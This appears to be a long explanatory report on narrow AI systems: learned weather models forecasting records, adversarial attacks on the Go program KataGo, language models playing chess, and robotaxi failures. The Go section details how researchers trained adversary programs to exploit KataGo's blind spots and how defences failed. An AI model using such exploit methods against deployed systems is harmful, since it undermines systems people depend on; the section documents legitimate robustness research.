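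Many other formulas would fit the three past days, and, as with the no-free-lunch theorem, the data alone are not enough to determine which is right. Physicists can choose between them because their evidence for the equations comes from laboratories and many other flows of air and water, as well as from weather records. A neural network might find the right relationship by itself, but it is not guaranteed to. Messori and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment with a simple system of three equations that is chaotic, like weather. A network trained on the system's full range of behaviour reproduced it almost perfectly. When the researchers left part of that range out of the training data, the network did very badly there, although the same three equations applied throughout.

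Soon after its launch, AIFS failed in a similar way without any extreme weather, when it began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) traced the fault to a new version of the physical model, which had changed the soil-moisture values that AIFS started from. In training, AIFS had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rainfall. The two usually occur together because rain wets the soil, but changing a soil-moisture value in the input does not cause rain. ECMWF corrected the inputs and retrained AIFS with less weight on soil moisture.

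The earlier cases fit this distinction between causes and regularities better than the one between rules and learning. Robodebt's averaging was a fixed rule, but it relied on steady pay, a regularity that did not hold for most of the people it covered. MYCIN's rules linked bacteria to drugs but did not cover how cholera kills.

Numerical models also rely on tuning. Many processes, such as the rising air in a thundercloud, are too small for the grid, so modellers represent them with approximations and tune these to give good forecasts. Haiden (2026), in slides for ECMWF's users, shows that temperature forecasts improve substantially when the centre adjusts a setting for how readily plants release water. Messori and colleagues warn that approximations tuned on ordinary conditions may work less well in extremes.

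Physical models can also fail in record events. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the American High Plains and lowered the temperature at one point by 13.8°C in ten seconds. In forecasts made three to four days ahead, the physical models moved the front too slowly. The learned models got its timing and position right but did not reproduce the sharp drop in temperature. Researchers who studied the event suspected that the learned models were relying on the typical speed of past fronts, which happened to match the speed of this one.

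### Does the record test measure extrapolation?

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) object to how Zhang and colleagues compared the models. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give one forecast, and training to minimise squared error pushes it towards the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead forecasts one of those outcomes. An average is a good forecast overall, but it usually underestimates extremes.

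The effect can be large. Suppose temperatures at some place vary around normal in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5°C, and a physical model's forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.5°C. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is then 80% of the departure from normal that the physical model predicts. These invented figures give the following typical (root mean square) errors:

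| Actual temperature | Physical forecast | 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 2.5°C | 2.2°C |
| 10°C above normal | 2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 15°C above normal | 2.5°C | 3.6°C |
| 20°C above normal | 2.5°C | 4.5°C |

The 80% forecast is better overall but worse on extremes, and its error grows with the margin by which an event breaks the record. The example produces this pattern without any limit on extrapolation, though Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern and took it as evidence of such a limit.

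This objection does not easily explain why the gap was widest at short range, when the outcome is least uncertain and averaging should matter least. The choice of reference data may be part of the reason. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the learned models against ERA5 but HRES against its own starting conditions, which should make its short-range forecasts look more accurate. They also scored versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES's data, and HRES still scored better.

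Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, scoring all the models against the same dataset each time. In two-day forecasts of ERA5's heat and cold records, all three learned models were more accurate than HRES when scored against ERA5 and less accurate when scored against HRES's own data. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models with either dataset. The evidence that learned models underestimate record winds is therefore firmer than the evidence about temperature.

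### Ensembles in the 2026 tests

Forecasters can avoid the averaging problem with an ensemble, which can give a record some probability even if the ensemble's average stays below it. Wessel and colleagues compared two learned ensembles, GenCast and Google's WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They counted a heat record when the temperature exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

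| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Typical error of the ensemble average on records |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physical ensemble | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1°C |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9°C |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9°C |
| Physical ensemble after a statistical correction | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9°C |

The ranges cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. The correction in the last row adjusts the physical ensemble's average and spread with a small formula, fitted at each place to two earlier years of forecasts. It removed most of the complete misses, but the learned ensembles still gave better probabilities than the corrected one. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw physical ensemble by 24%, GenCast improved on it by 21%, and the corrected ensemble improved on it by 14%.

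The learned ensembles also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were hotter than every learned forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble. The results against ERA5 were mixed.

WeatherNext 2 complicates the claim about extrapolation because the version behind the public 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021. Some of the 2022 "records" may therefore have been no hotter than days in its 2018–2021 training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues, who tested four learned ensembles, avoided this problem by defining records using data from 1979 to 2021. Their main score penalises both missed records and false alarms. Measured against ERA5, the learned ensembles scored 18–34% better than ECMWF's for heat and 34–41% better for cold two days ahead. Ten days ahead, the advantage fell to 2–10% for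 heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind, three of the four did better than ECMWF's at the record threshold, but two of those three lost their lead in long-range forecasts of winds far above it.

Most of the advantage on heat came from cases in which no record was set. For WeatherNext 2, such cases accounted for about 99% of the gain two days ahead, and its forecasts for the actual records were 3% worse than ECMWF's on a related measure. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, since people stop heeding warnings that prove wrong, but it is not evidence that a model can predict unprecedented heat. The cold results are stronger evidence of skill at predicting extremes, because all four learned ensembles did better on the most extreme cold that occurred. However, there were only 203 such cases, many of them probably from the same cold spells.

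Messori and colleagues concluded in November that physical models generally still forecast record-breaking events better than learned models do. They reviewed only peer-reviewed work, nearly all of it on single forecasts, so they did not consider these two preprints. Zhang and Engelke told Physics World (2026) that they suspect learned ensembles have similar limits and are now testing them.

The gap has also narrowed for cyclone strength, which earlier learned models underestimated. They did so partly because the grid of their training data, at about 28 km, is too coarse to capture a storm's strongest winds. Alet and colleagues also trained their model on a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms, and it then predicted intensity better than the specialised American physical model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined 178 cyclones and found that two operational learned models outperformed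 ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near the storms than over the globe as a whole. Neither study repeated the test of removing the strongest storms from the training data.

### Using both

Hybrid models are meant to use physical equations where these are reliable and learn the rest. NeuralGCM, for example, computes large-scale air movement from equations and uses neural networks for processes too small for its grid. Wessel and colleagues could not include it in their main comparison because it does not forecast temperature near the ground.

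More evidence supports other hybrids. Canadian researchers steered the large-scale winds of a physical model towards GraphCast's forecast, which made the physical model more accurate and kept its fine detail. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, another team ran a detailed physical model inside Pangu-Weather's forecast of the surrounding weather. This gave useful predictions of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when a physical model supplied the surrounding weather. Messori and colleagues found that hybrids gave some of the largest and most consistent gains for extremes, though performance can still fall in unusual conditions.

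Zhang and colleagues recommend running physical and learned models side by side, as ECMWF does. If the two disagree about a possible record, the forecaster has a reason to look more closely, which a learned forecast stuck below the old maximum would not provide on its own. Which forecast to act on depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Messori and colleagues describe a 2026 study that found HRES caught more extremes and AIFS raised fewer false alarms. HRES was therefore worth more to users for whom protection was cheap relative to their possible losses, and AIFS was worth more to those for whom it was expensive.

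## Go and chess programs against attackers and against language models

Programs have beaten the best humans at chess and Go for years. In 2022, however, researchers found a strategy that beats KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, in more than 97% of games, even though the same strategy loses to amateurs. Both games look much easier for a narrow system than weather forecasting, because their rules are short and never change, and every game ends with a clear result. In forecasting, nobody can list every state the atmosphere might reach, and a record heatwave can push a learned model beyond its training data.

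### Search and learned evaluation

A modern game engine has an evaluation, which estimates who is ahead in a position, and a search, which explores how play might continue. Chess engines usually give the evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, used an evaluation formula its engineers wrote by hand. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, once used a handwritten formula too but now uses a neural network, as Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) recount in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*.

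Stockfish can evaluate millions of positions a second, and it saves time by abandoning moves that cannot be best. Suppose it calculates that one move leaves it at least 30 centipawns ahead whatever the opponent does. Once it finds that one reply to a second move would leave it 100 centipawns behind, it can drop the second move without examining the other replies. Stockfish's rating is about 3653, nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, according to Jacobs in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*.

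KataGo's neural network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The program's search follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Each repetition of this process is called a visit, and more visits make KataGo stronger.

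KataGo learns much like AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind. The program plays against itself, and training adjusts its network to predict the moves that the search chose and who won. A better network improves the search, which provides better moves to learn from. DeepMind used this method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but a network trained on one game cannot play the others. AlphaZero is therefore a general learning method that produces narrow players, which is consistent with Sutton's argument about general methods. It has also influenced older engines such as Stockfish, whose developers can now train its network on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

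### Training a program to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo. They could enter any position into KataGo's network and see the output, but they had no access to the network's internal settings. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began with random play, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version or allowed KataGo more search.

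The first adversary exploited how Go games end. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and the game ends when both pass. The adversary left some stones inside an area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without removing them, the adversary passed too, and KataGo got no points for that area under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

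The researchers trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, known as a cyclic group, and then captures the whole ring by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. That estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, so a fallback that relied on KataGo's confidence would come too late.

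| KataGo's search per move | Version | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Original | 50 | 72% |

Searching further ahead helps KataGo against attackers, but it is not a practical defence. KataGo is already much stronger than any human with 4,096 visits per move. With 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still loses most games to the attacker.

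Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human amateurs can still beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, studied its games and learned to use the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other people have since used the attack on several more leading Go programs.

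Beating KataGo in ordinary play is much harder. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a July 2026 match with a two-stone head start. He had prepared for months, and many experts had said that winning even one game would be a success. Shin won the last game with calm, territorial play but said he could not be sure of repeating the result. Pelrine had beaten KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start, although he faced an older version.

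### Three attempts at a defence

A person can explain to a beginner how to avoid losing a ring of stones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of teaching this to KataGo, and new adversaries defeated all three.

KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest method, starting a small share of the program's training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary then stopped winning, but a version of it that was trained further beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. After the developer added examples of the new attack, another variant beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because Go forbids repeating an earlier position.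 That attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched further.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the newest one still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence provided some protection.

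The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether stones are safe, and that this test fails for large groups. The researchers therefore trained a Go program based on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program played at about the level of top professionals, but it lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it.

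Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play causes the weakness, since the type of network does not explain it. If both sides in every training game misjudge rings in the same way, neither exploits the other's mistake, and the network gets no signal to correct it. The researchers think that training against a much wider range of attacks might work, but in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

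KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement by a company that sells game analysis, describes the new networks as significantly stronger and less prone to misreading complicated fights. Strength in ordinary games is weak evidence that they can resist the attack, because earlier versions of KataGo were also far stronger than any human and were still vulnerable to it. However, Tseng and colleagues left open the possibility that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

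### Why ordinary testing missed it

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the ring. That could happen if the weakness rarely mattered in ordinary play. Suppose, for illustration, that it decides one ordinary game in 100,000. Someone who tested KataGo on 10,000 such games would have about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once, and might dismiss it as a stray loss. In the expected-loss formula, the share p of outside cases would be 0.001%, and KataGo would look almost perfect. An attacker who can steer nearly every game into a ring raises p to nearly 100% without changing the program.

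Narrow systems are easier to test than general ones, but testing them completely can still be impossible. Go's inputs are exactly defined, and there are about 10^172 possible positions. Ring positions are legal, so they are nominally within KataGo's operating domain, but its training had hardly covered them. Unlike MYCIN, KataGo has no list of concepts to check for gaps, so the researchers had to train another program to find its mistake. KataGo's narrowness limits it to placing a stone or passing, but does not make its choice of move predictable.

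The researchers could state exactly when passing was unsafe, so one hand-written rule ended the pass trick. The ring is easy to describe to a person but harder to turn into a rule, because the adversaries kept finding new sizes and arrangements of it.

Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They cite another team's similar attack, which won 65% of games against a private copy of AlphaZero using 800 visits, but that evidence also comes from a game. The weakness does little harm to someone who uses KataGo to study their own games, but it matters more for tasks such as detecting card fraud, where people profit from finding cases the program gets wrong.

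### Language models playing unaided

Language models can play chess too, although nobody built them specifically for it. Ratings show how far behind the engines they are. Under the standard Elo system, a player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Someone rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9 points in 100 games. Ratings from different websites or tests are not directly comparable. The formula assumes that one number captures a player's strength. This is only roughly true, since amateurs beat an adversary that beats KataGo.

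Early language models often failed to finish a game. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 that lost every game against the weakest setting of Stockfish because it repeatedly made illegal moves. By 2023 another researcher had estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating at about 1750. But in a different test, *LLM CHESS* (2025), only OpenAI's o3 scored above the average Chess.com user's rating of 611, so the set-up of a test has a large effect on the result.

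The rate of illegal moves also depends on the set-up. In *ChessArena* (2025), 8.7% of the moves by ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 were illegal when it had to work out the legal moves itself, compared with 0.3% when the prompt listed them. Without a list, o3 made illegal moves 1.6% of the time, but another 51.1% of its answers were in a format the test could not use. Maia-1100, a small neural network trained to imitate human players of modest ability, made no illegal moves and finished above every language model. Even a low error rate matters in a long game. A model that made an illegal move 2% of the time, independently at each turn, would make at least one in 55% of games lasting 40 moves.

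In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data competitions, launched a public contest, Game Arena. Eight language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, played a knockout chess tournament, which o3 won. The models received the game as text and had no tools, according to the organisers' statement in Chessdom. Because a knockout involves few games, a separate ranking would be based on many games between every pair of models, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led that ranking in February 2026. The ranking compares language models only with one another, so it does not show how they would do against people or engines.

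The highest ratings for general models in 2026 come from Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen at Princeton University. They rate GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, on a scale matched to fast games on the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. The same study rates Leela Chess Zero's network at 2987 when it plays without search, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). At these ratings, Gemini would score about 1 point in 100 games against that network. Both general models are strong players by ordinary human standards, but a far smaller narrow system would still easily beat them. GPT-6 Astra and other newer models may do better.

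*ChessBench* (2026), a paper with the byline "Claude.ai", reports that only 8% of Claude Opus's moves were legal, rising to 73% when the model received a list of legal moves. A model that failed so often could not reach the ratings in the Princeton study. The Princeton figures are the better guide to what the strongest models can do, because the studies tested different models and a paper credited to a chatbot needs independent confirmation.

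Language models might still be better than chess programs at recognising a position that makes no sense. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a test position with a white pawn on White's first row, where no white pawn can stand. Stockfish evaluated it and put White 511 centipawns ahead. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek Chat also gave it a score. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position and correctly explained why. One position cannot show how often each model would notice such an error, but it does show that being general doesn't guarantee noticing one. A simple rule-bound program that checks whether positions are valid also rejected it, using very little computation.

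### General systems that use or write narrow ones

Game Arena banned tools to measure what the models could do unaided. Outside a contest, someone who wants good chess moves has no reason to ban tools. A language model that can call Stockfish can play Stockfish's moves, so its own chess ability hardly matters as long as it enters the position correctly and copies the answer. Ordinary software can pass the position to the engine and check that the move is legal, while the language model works out what the user wants and explains the answer.

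Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen joined the two kinds of system more closely in Queen, a program that connects Leela's network to a small language model so that the language model can use the network's internal analysis of the board while it writes. They first trained the connection on simple questions, such as which pieces attack a certain square, and then trained Queen to recommend a move and explain it. In each later round, Queen analysed the positions its best candidate moves would lead to, combined those analyses into a better explanation of the original position, and trained on the result. Over seven rounds its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's.

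Nearly all of Queen's strength comes from its narrow part, Leela's network. Without it, the language model has a rating of 514 and lost all 32 of its games, Novaknown reports. Queen is also rated 290 points below Leela's network alone, a gap at which it would score about 16 out of 100 in games against that network. But Queen explains its moves in plain English, which Leela cannot do. Bhaskar and colleagues assessed the explanations by Queen's playing strength, its success at chess puzzles and another language model's ratings of their coherence. None of these measures tests whether the stated reasons produced the move.

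A general system can also write a narrow one. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives language models one hour to write a program that then plays the strategy game StarCraft without them. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. The one-hour limit held the models back, and they did better when they spent more of the hour on practice games against strong opponents. The finished program is still narrow, so its users would have to test it for weaknesses.

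An agent that calls a narrow tool takes on the tool's weaknesses as well as its strengths. An agent that relied on KataGo would lose to the ring attack unless it recognised the ring and overruled KataGo in time. As with Meehl's broken legs, it would also have to avoid overruling KataGo when there was no ring.

An agent has a better reason to overrule an engine when it knows something the engine leaves out. Chess engines assume that both sides will play perfectly, so they don't account for which positions a particular person finds difficult. Grandmasters prepare with engines but sometimes choose a slightly inferior move that their opponent is unlikely to have studied. Jacobs describes a game at the 2024 Candidates Tournament in which Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu, then 18, played a move that engines had long rated as flawed. His opponent had to work out the replies at the board, and Praggnanandhaa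 won.

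## Driverless taxis in situations they were not prepared for

A driverless taxi has to handle a much wider range of situations than a Go program, which only deals with stones on a board. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs by far the largest driverless taxi (robotaxi) service in the United States. On city streets, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But they have also driven past stopped school buses, into flood water and into closed freeway lanes, sometimes after Waymo had changed the software to prevent such errors.

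### How a robotaxi drives

A typical robotaxi's software repeats three stages many times a second. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) into a description of nearby vehicles, people, signs and traffic lights. Prediction estimates where the vehicles and people will move in the next few seconds. Planning compares possible paths for the car, discards any that break fixed rules, such as stopping at a red light, and picks the best of the rest.

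Perception and prediction are largely learned, because nobody could write rules for recognising every cyclist or predicting what each one will do. Planning usually mixes learned parts with rules that engineers write. A robotaxi therefore relies on both learning and rules, but it is still a narrow system because all it can do is drive around a limited area.

Engineers map the lanes, kerbs and signals in advance, and the company decides on which roads and in what weather the cars may drive. This operating domain is defined partly by a map, and Waymo can shrink it within a day.

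Waymo describes its system as Level 4, a category in an industry standard. A Level 4 system does all the driving within specified areas or conditions and must reach a safe stop by itself if something fails, as NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains. Nobody in the car has to take over. When the software cannot determine how to proceed, the car sends a question to remote staff. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, the staff send back advice but do not take control of the car, and the car then usually continues.

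### Crash rates against human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's own analysis. The company estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

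Waymo counts its crashes using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. The human rates come from police records in the same cities, weighted towards the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. With this correction, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

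In a more independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, reviewed 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. It found that Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million driverless miles, while human drivers in the same places and years had 4.06 per million miles, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*.

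Insurance claims are a third measure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper, summarises a study of claims from 25.3 million miles of driving. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's research includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

| Evidence | Driverless miles | Who produced it | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
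| Crash reports | 271.3 million | Waymo | Injury crashes 82% lower, serious-injury crashes 95% lower |
| Crash reports | About 50 million | IIHS | Police-reportable crashes 68% lower, injury crashes 81% lower |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Waymo with Swiss Re | Property-damage claims 88% lower, bodily-injury claims 92% lower |

Newer cars have better safety equipment, so part of Waymo's advantage might come from the car rather than the driving software. The claims study also compared Waymo with the latest generation of human-driven cars, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

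The advantage varies by place and type of crash. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. The smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes makes sense because a careful robotaxi can avoid hitting the car ahead but can do less about the driver behind.

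*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) supports this pattern without using mileage figures. It compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars. If the rate of one crash type falls by more than the total rate, that type should make up a smaller share of the remaining crashes. The study found that its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes were in the same direction as the earlier ones.

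These studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. They provide much less evidence about freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes them. They also provide much less evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes are rare. Traffic in the United States kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so even average human driving would lead to only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered.

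Crash rates also leave out most of the failures described below, such as blocking a fire engine or speeding past road workers, because the cars didn't hit anything.

### Cruise and the pull-over rule

The worst known robotaxi failure in San Francisco came from a fallback maneuver, pulling over to the side of the road. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet.

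Cruise told NHTSA the following month that its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to move out of traffic. That is sensible after a scrape, because a stationary car in a live lane may cause another crash. But the rule relied on the assumption that leaving the lane would make the situation safer, which was false here because the pedestrian was under the car.

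The software did not detect its mistake, and the movement ended too quickly for remote staff to prevent it. An attentive human driver who had just hit someone would probably have left the car where it was and got out to look, although the driver who first hit the woman fled.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. But regulators had already withdrawn its permit, and the company eventually stopped operating, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* recounts. California's regulator had also accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging.

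### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. Its engineers had foreseen that traffic lights might go dark, and the cars treated each dark light as a four-way stop, as the law requires of human drivers. The cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark lights that day.

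However, some cars also sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights flashing and added to the traffic jams.

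Suppose cars send 60 requests a minute and staff can answer 40. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 requests are waiting. A car that sends a new request then waits 600 / 40 = 15 minutes for an answer. Even if requests then drop to 20 a minute, staff need another half an hour to clear the backlog.

The same staff would have seemed more than enough on an ordinary day. Suppose the fleet normally sends 20 requests a minute, for unrelated reasons such as a badly parked lorry or an odd-looking sign. If the requests are independent, more than 40 would arrive in about one minute in 40,000, or roughly once a month, and staff would clear the excess almost at once. In a power cut, the requests arrive together because every car meets the same problem. A fallback sized for independent problems can therefore fail when most of the fleet needs it.

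The example keeps the rate of requests constant. In practice, a car that is already waiting may send no new requests, which would slow the growth of the queue. But a car that stops in a lane blocks the vehicles behind it. Smith pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and speculated that a badly managed queue could make delays spiral. Staff might have to free certain cars before others could move, which is difficult if the software handles each car separately.

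Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long they waited. Before Waymo attributed the problem to a backlog of requests, outside experts suspected that the power cut had disrupted the mobile network and that cars could not reach the remote staff at all. Both problems could have occurred at once.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had heard that stationary Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned the company's chief executive to ask that Waymo remove them. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day. Human drivers also got stuck in the jams, and police officers had to direct traffic, but a human taxi driver can move through a dark signal without waiting for an answer from an office.

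Waymo decided to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation. The cars then send fewer requests to staff, but this also removes some of the human checking that the company had thought prudent. Hiring 50% more staff would have been enough for the hypothetical power cut but perhaps not for an earthquake. The company could also let one employee answer the same question for every car in a district, since the answer is usually the same at neighboring dark signals.

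Smith argued that a car that waits for advice in a live lane where a human driver would not stop has not reached a safe stop and arguably doesn't qualify as Level 4. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, both want operators to meet extra requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Their proposal fits the queue example, because a larger fleet has more problems and more cars that can meet the same problem at once.

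### Past a stopped school bus

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo car that had stopped for such a bus and then driven around the front of it, close to students getting off.

Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this problem until August 2025, when Waymo released software that used a different method to predict what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was holding the bus up, and the car drove on.

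MYCIN's builders had worried that adding a new rule could break old ones. Here, improving one stage broke a rule in another, although nobody had changed the rule. The prediction software and the feature might both have passed separate tests.

Waymo found the cause in October and installed a correction in 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. When it announced the formal recall in December, it declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts, because it believed the correction was sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

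On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent remote staff a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car had detected a possible school bus, and the failure this time came from the agent's answer rather than from a queue.

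Human drivers at the scene did no better. People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus during that stop. In the invented comparison in the first section, a handover had little downside and somebody competent was available. Neither was true here, on a clear, dry morning.

### Flood water, cones and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed and drove into it. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow but not stop for flooding on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo had no complete fix ready, so it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads likely to flood.

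In Phoenix, six Waymos drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving. After it lifted the restriction, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off closed lanes on 18 May. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, one passenger, Elliot Slade, said that his car sped up as it passed the warning lights and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

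In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car that swerves to avoid another hazard can enter a closed lane even if it has identified the cones correctly. In the second half of June, Waymo installed new software in 3,871 cars. The update changed how the cars recognise construction zones and prioritise hazards, and it slowed them when they might be in a construction zone.

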